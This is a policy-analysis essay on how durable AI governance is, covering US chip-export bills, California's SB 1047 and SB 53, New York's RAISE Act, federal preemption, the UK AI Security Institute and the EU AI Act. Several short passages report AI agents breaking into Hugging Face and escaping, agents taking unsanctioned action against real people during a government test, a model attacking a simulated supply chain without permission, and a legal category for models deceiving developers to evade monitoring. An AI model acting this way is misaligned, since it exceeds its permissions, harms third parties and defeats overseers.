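| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track where advanced chips are and report suspected diversion |
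| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce explicit power over rented computing |

By 3 December 2026 Congress had not passed a final version of the defense bill. Senate Democrats had blocked debate on 14 July over the war with Iran and the bill's total cost. The House passed its version on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while JNS's *House passes defense spending bill over objections to Israel provision* gives it as 216 to 212. By then Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's version (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). In mid-October the Senate text was still the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important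 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026)).

After the Nvidia affair, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final text of the defense bill. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That day, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of AI controls gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. In the same article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in a bill that raises defense spending. But Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

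The previous year's defense bill also gives supporters reason for caution. The Senate version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators removed it amid White House opposition. The bill did codify limits on American investment in Chinese technology, including AI, as Mondaq's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* describes. Those limits began in August 2023 as a Biden executive order, a weaker legal form than a statute, and became law with Trump's signature because both parties wanted them.

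Opponents argue that strict controls help China build its own industry. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, after which foreign manufacturers advertised satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning about permanent rules. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against new restrictions, because Huawei grew even though Commerce was approving H200 sales during much of that period.

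The revised AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest to fixing the weakness that the H200 decision exposed, since officials can't license a sale that a statute bans. Congressional review alone would do less. Its sponsors modeled it on the process for foreign arms sales, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, which a president can veto. Tracking chips would give Commerce better evidence of smuggling, but the department would still have to act on it. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, more than three weeks after the Times story.

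## State frontier AI laws and the fight over preemption

No federal statute requires developers of frontier models to plan for catastrophes or report accidents. California has required both since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. Neither a president nor a governor can cancel these laws alone, so they are legally stronger than anything the White House did in 2023. But California's first attempt, which came out of the same rush as Biden's order, failed.

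### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, the Democrat about to enter Congress, introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on 7 February 2024, 100 days after Biden signed his order. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) has the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations and its definition of a large computing cluster, including the connection speed. The bill added a second test, that training had to cost more than $100 million.

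California's SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than the 2023 executive order did. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the means to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, under standards set by a new state board.

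OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded, after winning amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense lobbying campaign against the bill, which would have set a de facto national standard because companies can't easily train a separate model for California.

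Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for something risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The objection about size doesn't explain the veto very well, because the law he signed a year later also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

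Newsom left room for state regulation, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. As an example of the expert guidance policymakers needed, he cited work on national security risks by the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed eight months later, dropping the word "safety".

### How SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier models. Its final report, in June 2025, emphasized disclosure and compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then rewrote his pending bill, SB 53, around the group's findings. Newsom signed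 the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Dangerous models | The developer may not release them | The developer publishes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks |
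| Shutdown | The developer must be able to carry one out | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat offenses | $1 million |

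Wiener kept protections for whistleblowers and the plan for a public computing cluster, but gave up most of the powers to block companies' actions. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

The working group explains why the new bill relied on disclosure, but it doesn't explain all the concessions. The extra year gave experts time to improve the proposal, but it also let lobbyists weaken it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to satisfy opponents. Legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

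Newsom was the most important person to change sides. Anthropic went from qualified approval of SB 1047 to open support for SB 53. Three trade groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), offered to drop their opposition if legislators made further changes. The state Senate passed the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The law also makes part of the voluntary pledges of July 2023 enforceable, which no federal measure has done. In the text of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but inconsistently. They must now publish one, follow it and not mislead the public about it. California sets no standard for what the framework must achieve, so a company can comply by writing a lax one and following it.

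The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without physically hurting anyone, so whether the law required a report to California probably depends on how one reads that phrase.

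### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Alex Bores's original bill, like SB 1047, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's and signed it in December. It applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and requires them to publish their safety frameworks. The law is stricter than California's on reporting and fines. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

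Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, reviving the part of SB 1047 that California had given up. California passed its own auditing laws in September 2026, a year after Wiener had dropped audits from SB 53. Starting with a modest law may have made audits easier to require, since auditors can check companies against the safety frameworks they already publish. The agents that escaped that summer probably also helped the California laws pass.

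A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations has appeared in Biden's order, SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, the federal FRONTIER Act and a bill in Utah. Trump revoked the order, but its threshold has become law in two of the largest states. Federal drafters have also borrowed from California's SB 53, using its casualty, damage and revenue figures in the Great American AI Act.

### Washington's attempts to displace state law

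In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senators were less united than that margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz but abandoned it, and Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed.

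Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. A Justice Department memo established the task force to argue, among other things, that such laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband fund not needed for building networks. The Commerce Department was to identify those laws by 11 March 2026.

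In March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would set a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. In the draft, the FTC argues that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

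EPIC is right on the main point, that a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override a state law, and so can an agency using power that Congress gave it. Trump's order could direct lawyers and withhold some money, but the next president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

Federal pressure has worked better against bills than against enacted laws. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed publishing and incident-reporting requirements much like California's. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican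 senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Many factors affect a primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't keep him from winning, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

### What has reached the courts

The Justice Department has backed xAI, Musk's AI company, against two states, and neither case concerns a frontier law.

The first target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. The act exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, one of the department's arguments was that this exemption allowed unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution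 requires. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes an assistant attorney general referring to "woke DEI ideology".

Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court issued no ruling, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement based on notifying people. In EPIC's view, the new law removed important testing requirements. It gave the administration much of what it wanted without a win in court.

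The second case concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images from ordinary pictures of people. xAI sued on free-speech grounds on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had delayed for almost three months after the law passed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not assess whether the ban is constitutional, according to the same source. xAI has appealed.

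So these cases are very weak evidence of whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act would survive a challenge. The discrimination argument wouldn't fit either law. The interstate commerce argument has been difficult to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected out-of-state farmers. A free-speech challenge is easier to imagine, because both laws require companies to publish statements about their own products.

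### One national rule or many

The industry objects first to the number of state laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a conference in December 2026 that states define AI products differently and sometimes impose conflicting duties. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. In his view, small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

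CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the economic growth that CCIA expects faster AI adoption to bring, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions.

Schruers has a good point about conflicting definitions, but it is a weak argument against the frontier laws. Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers, and New York deliberately moved its text toward California's. SB 53 also lets state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. The same law stops California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models, which suggests that the state also sees the benefit of uniform rules when it sets them.

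State officials from both parties have responded that Congress should set AI rules without overriding state rules. Twenty-six attorneys general asked in September 2026 for federal safety testing and incident reporting without preemption, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). In November, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks while states handle the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

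Taken literally, the governors' proposal would give the federal government responsibility for catastrophic risk, the whole subject of SB 53. Although Fiefia wrote a frontier bill, he told the December conference that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Frontier laws may therefore be the ones states would give up most readily if Congress first passed something at least as strong. Fiefia objects to freezing state law for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Neither he nor EPIC's director expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

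### Slower success or second window

SB 1047 came out of the 2023 push for AI governance and shared its ambitions. SB 53 was signed almost 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced. By then the proposal had lost most of its force, but it had the support of a leading developer and the governor. SB 53 has since stayed in force through almost a year of federal pressure on state AI laws. Patience seems to have worked, though it is hard to tell how much of that success is due to the law's weakness, since companies have less reason to fight a requirement to publish what many of them already published voluntarily.

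Colorado is better evidence that haste matters. Its legislature passed the 2024 act about four weeks after it was introduced. Governor Polis signed it with reservations, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), and legislators postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect. The act was a statute, and Polis signed both it and its replacement, so neither weak legal form nor a change of party can explain why it was replaced. Federal pressure contributed, but Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the original. A slower process might have settled those disagreements before the act passed, or produced no act at all.

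Biden's order was revoked after the presidency changed parties, and the state frontier laws have not yet faced such a change. Democrats governed California, New York and Illinois when the laws passed and still do, so no hostile successor has had the chance to repeal one. The laws are legally secure for now, but there is little public evidence of how they work. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the summary contains almost nothing after a year like 2026, the most likely explanation will be the narrow definition of an incident.

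## The UK institute and the EU AI Act as comparisons

The British government set up its AI testing institute as quickly as the United States set up its own, and also without a statute. If speed or the lack of a statute were enough to ruin such an institute, both should have declined. The European Union, by contrast, spent more than three years on a law, the AI Act.

### A change of party in London

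In 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even them. That June he launched a Frontier AI Taskforce to bring AI researchers into government. In answer to a parliamentary question recorded by Parallel Parliament, a minister said it had 14 of them. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, which Sunak announced at the Bletchley summit. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and a free public testing platform, Inspect, and had announced plans for an office in San Francisco.

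Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, so the new ministers wanted to go further than the Conservatives had. That November, Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* that the institute had evaluated 16 models and that the government planned to put it on a statutory footing. Jade Leung had become the institute's chief technology officer before the election and still held the post in 2026.

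The government renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris and almost four months before the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the American institute's name. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But in a letter to Parliament ten days later, Kyle, the science secretary, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute kept working on risks from the models themselves. A year later, it and its partners had raised £27 million for outside research on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) and chosen 60 projects.

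| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Department's decision, no statute |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, about $88 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British number, by Transformer's estimate |
| Its own assessments of named models since June 2026 | Published | Stopped |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute, and the dollar conversion uses The New York Times' exchange rate. They are consistent with the ratio of about one to eight that AP reported. The gap is growing, because HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It is unclear how many years the money has to cover, but the sum equals about 16 years of the American center's budget.

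### What the institute published in 2026

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. The institute's list of publications shows no slowdown after that.

| 2026 | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Significant improvement on simulated cyberattacks with many steps |
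| Spring | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish |
| July | Kimi K3, a Chinese model, tested jointly with the American center | Less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | More likely than earlier OpenAI models to attack a simulated supply chain without permission |

According to The New York Times, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Ministers used them almost immediately. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* warned that Mythos was better at attacking computers than any model the institute had assessed, and that the capabilities of frontier models were now doubling every four months, down from eight. That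 wording was too broad, because the institute's own post on the trend measures the length of hacking tasks in what it calls a "narrow" set of tests.

The Kimi K3 report appeared in late July, weeks after the White House told the American center to stop publishing model assessments. At least one of the center's findings therefore still reached the public through the UK institute.

Later that summer the institute had to disclose that, during one of its own routine hacking tests, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why the model, Mythos 5, had done this. The disclosure is good evidence that the institute could still publish embarrassing findings, and it is also evidence that government testers, like companies, can fail to contain a dangerous model.

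The institute has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their best models. It shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so its public record is incomplete.

### Access on American terms

In August 2026 Narayan, by then minister for AI, told Reuters it was "really, really unique" that Britain could examine frontier models before release, access it shared only with the United States, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Less than two months later, Britain had lost some of that access. A British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already held back its latest version of Mythos without explaining why.

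The interruption lasted a few weeks. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. During the interruption, a foreign government had more influence than British ministers over what the institute could examine.

Labour planned a statute in 2024 that might have helped. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, again promised AI legislation, but the government still hadn't introduced a bill by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Biden could blame a divided Congress for the lack of legislation, but Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons.

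In November a Commons committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes the committee's proposal for a bill in the next session and a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. The institute would remain the technical adviser. Such a law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop the US government from forbidding an American company to share a model early.

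### Why the British institute kept its function

The two offices differ most obviously in funding, which is partly a result of political support. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the Labour government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, on top of what the Conservatives had already spent. A larger budget lets an office test more models and keep more staff, but it wouldn't have protected the American center from an instruction to stop publishing.

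Recruitment from AI laboratories helped the British institute. Leung had led OpenAI's governance team, and the chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Pay below the senior level is capped at £145,000, and some recruits turned down offers worth millions. The American institute also attracted well-known researchers in 2024, so early recruitment doesn't distinguish the two very well. Politicians in the two countries later differed in how they treated experts with ties to a company. Collin Burns lost the American directorship within days, probably because he had worked at Anthropic. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the British institute and has stayed under three prime ministers.

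A permanent civil service also makes a change of government less disruptive. A new British prime minister replaces the ministers and a small number of advisers, while a new American president fills about 4,000 posts. But civil servants carry out ministers' instructions, so a minister could probably have stopped the institute from publishing.

Britain's civil service is permanent, but its departments can still be broken up. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the three-year-old science department that housed the institute. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, under that office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Hogarth warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the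 House of Lords, said that a reorganization like this takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly.

The move to the Cabinet Office resembles the American plan to bring the center's leaders closer to the president. The British institute still published its Astra results and the analysis of its own incident after moving, so a testing office can evidently keep publishing when it is close to the head of government.

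Support from both main parties seems the best explanation, since it accounts for most of the other explanations. The institute was an opponent's project, but Labour had not campaigned against it, so Labour could adopt it and had little reason to cut its budget or replace its leaders. Industry wanted the institute too. The trade group techUK, in *Budget Bytes* (2026), counted the extra £120 million as a win because it had asked for more funding. But this support also makes Britain an easy test. No government hostile to the institute has yet taken office, so nobody knows whether the institute could survive one without a statute.

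### The international network

The two institutes were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose mission statement of 21 November 2024 listed offices from nine countries and the European Commission. Just over a year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that Britain had become its coordinator.

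The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and has published a document on best practice in testing. It has therefore lasted under its new name, though a hostile government has little reason to leave a network that shares methods and has no binding rules. The institute model is still spreading. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the next year.

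### The law that Europe wrote slowly

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and put heavier duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because it has no single purpose. In 2023 legislators therefore added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into other companies' products. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models that November, but negotiators agreed on a text in December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

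Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25, would have exceeded the European threshold but not the American one.

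The Act applies in stages, and the high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026. They didn't start. The Commission had proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, and the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives both dates). It made several changes:

- High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months.
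- High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.
- From 2 December 2026 the Act also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

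National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating these changes as a general pause, and the new bans support that view. But the delay is a real loss for someone whom a biased hiring system rejects in 2027. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus officially aimed to reduce the burden on companies and deal with problems in carrying out the Act. One problem was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow.

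A change of party doesn't explain the delay very well. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed postponing part of it, although the European Parliament had moved to the right in between. The Act took more than three years to pass, but that slow process didn't protect it for long. Legislators took about eight months to amend it.

The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million. The Commission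 has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

Legislators postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which they had considered longest, while the model rules they added during the rush of 2023 started on time. Haste probably doesn't explain either outcome. The high-risk duties affect a very large number of employers, banks and public bodies, many of which weren't ready, while the strictest model rules apply to a few rich developers that already tested their models.

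The British institute shows that an office built in a hurry need not decline within a few years, and the Omnibus shows that a statute's content can change after it passes. Neither case shows how often fast or slow policies fail, or how Britain's institute would have fared under a president like Trump. The European statute still made the retreat slower and more public than the American one. Legislators had to publish a proposal, negotiate it and pass a new law to postpone duties that an American president could have cancelled in a day.

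## Older US agencies and orders as a comparison

The AI measures of 2023 are too few and too recent to show how long such measures usually last. Political scientists have studied thousands of older American agencies, programs and executive orders, and have found that agencies created by statute tend to last longer than those set up by the executive branch alone. But these studies mostly record whether an agency still exists. Since 2025, several long-established bodies have lost much of their work while continuing to exist legally, and one has lost everything except its legal existence.

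### How often agencies end

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the government's own manual to follow 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He left out advisory bodies and offices too small for the manual to list. Herbert Kaufman's influential 1976 study had found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but he compared lists from 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency that began and ended between those years. Lewis included short-lived agencies and found 251 terminations. He reports this as 62 percent, though 251 out of 426 is 59 percent.

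Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how different factors affect the hazard, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Creation by statute has a coefficient of −0.73, which multiplies the hazard by e^−0.73 ≈ 0.48, so agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as those created by executive action. The hazard was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, since an agency's defenders then had fewer ways to block its opponents.

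The 251 endings over 6,477 agency-years give a risk of about 3.9 percent a year. If the yearly risk h stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − h)^t. With the risk rounded to 4 percent, an agency created by executive action has a 0.96^4 ≈ 0.85 chance of surviving four years and a 0.96^8 ≈ 0.72 chance of surviving eight. The other rows below halve the risk for a statute and multiply it by 1.67 for a president from the other party.

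| How the agency began | President's party | Yearly risk | Survives four years | Survives eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | Same as at its creation | 4.0% | 85% | 72% |
| Executive action | Other party | 6.7% | 76% | 58% |
| Statute | Same as at its creation | 2.0% | 92% | 85% |
| Statute | Other party | 3.3% | 87% | 76% |

The figures are only illustrative, because the 3.9 percent is an average over both kinds of agency and all kinds of president. Still, an agency created by executive action has roughly a three in four chance of outlasting a one-term president from the other party. The AI Safety Institute's survival to late 2026 is about what we would expect, so it is weak evidence that anything protected it.

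Lewis counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all change, but as a survivor if only its name changes. An agency that kept its name but lost nine-tenths of its staff would also be a survivor in his data.

### Why programs and reforms unravel

Congress changes programs more often than it abolishes them. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell used survival analysis to study all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Cuts, alterations and terminations were more common after control of Congress switched parties.

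The political scientist Eric Patashnik gave their main estimates in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a program has about a 1 percent chance of being terminated outright and a 4 to 5 percent chance of either ending or changing. Compounded over eight years, these rates give a program a 92 percent chance of surviving and about a 70 percent chance of surviving unchanged. Programs that last through their first decade are much more likely to continue as they are.

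In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examines why some widely praised reforms last while others unravel. According to Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008), the book rests on six case studies, so it offers explanations rather than an estimate of how likely a reform is to unravel in a given year. One of the reforms is the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which Congress repealed 16 months after passing it, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government notes. The act gave older Americans more health coverage and charged the better-off among them an extra tax. The tax came before many of the benefits, and the people who owed it were well organized.

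Most simple theories of durability have a hard time explaining this act's repeal. It was a statute, large majorities of both parties had voted for it, and neither the White House nor Congress changed parties before the repeal. But its supporters had angered the people who lost out under it before anyone was satisfied with its benefits.

In the interview, Patashnik argued that reforms last when they create supporters with something to lose, when people or companies make investments that would be expensive to undo, and when opponents are weakened or divided. He gave little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes, and much more to organized interests. He also cited research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed by one party alone, regardless of how many members voted for it.

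Patashnik's warning signs include benefits spread thinly over many people and losses concentrated on a few. Rules for frontier models fit this pattern because they make everyone slightly safer while a handful of rich companies bear the cost. To last, such rules need either an organized group that wants them or companies that would rather keep complying than change their practices again.

### Which executive orders successors revoke

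Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found support for her theory that how long an order lasts depends on its fixed features and on the changing politics around it.

The size of the political effect is uncertain. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, repeated Thrower's analysis and corrected several errors, including 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. With the corrected data, they could make most of the main effects positive, negative or statistically insignificant by changing the control variables. Disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust predictor. A single 1986 order, in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 earlier orders, accounts for about 23 percent of all the revocations Thrower counted. His White House described the revoked orders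 as obsolete or inactive.

Lowande and Poznansky analyzed nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. Presidents had formally revoked only about a quarter of them. The chance of revocation in the next presidential term was about 11 percent, and a successor from the other party raised it by about 4.5 percentage points.

Orders that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked, because revoking an order changes less once it has been carried out. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama recalled certain armored vehicles and other military equipment from local police, and the Defense Department scrapped much of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the police did not get the old vehicles back. The finished parts of Biden's AI order had some of the same protection.

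The 78 revocations of 20 January 2025 were exceptional by historical standards. Trump revoked eleven of Obama's orders on taking office in 2017, and Obama revoked nine of George W. Bush's in 2009. The increase began under Biden, who revoked dozens of Trump's orders in 2021. An estimate based on orders since 1937 probably understates the risk that a controversial order will be revoked today.

### Four tests of a statute

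If slow work and a basis in law protect a public body, that protection should have been visible after January 2025. NIST, CISA, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the National Science Board were all based in statute, but their statutes guaranteed different things.

| Body | Law | What the law fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, for its AI Risk Management Framework | A 2020 act on AI research | NIST must write a voluntary framework and update it periodically | Most of the contents |
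| CISA | An act of 2018 | The agency, its director and its general duties | How many people work on each duty |
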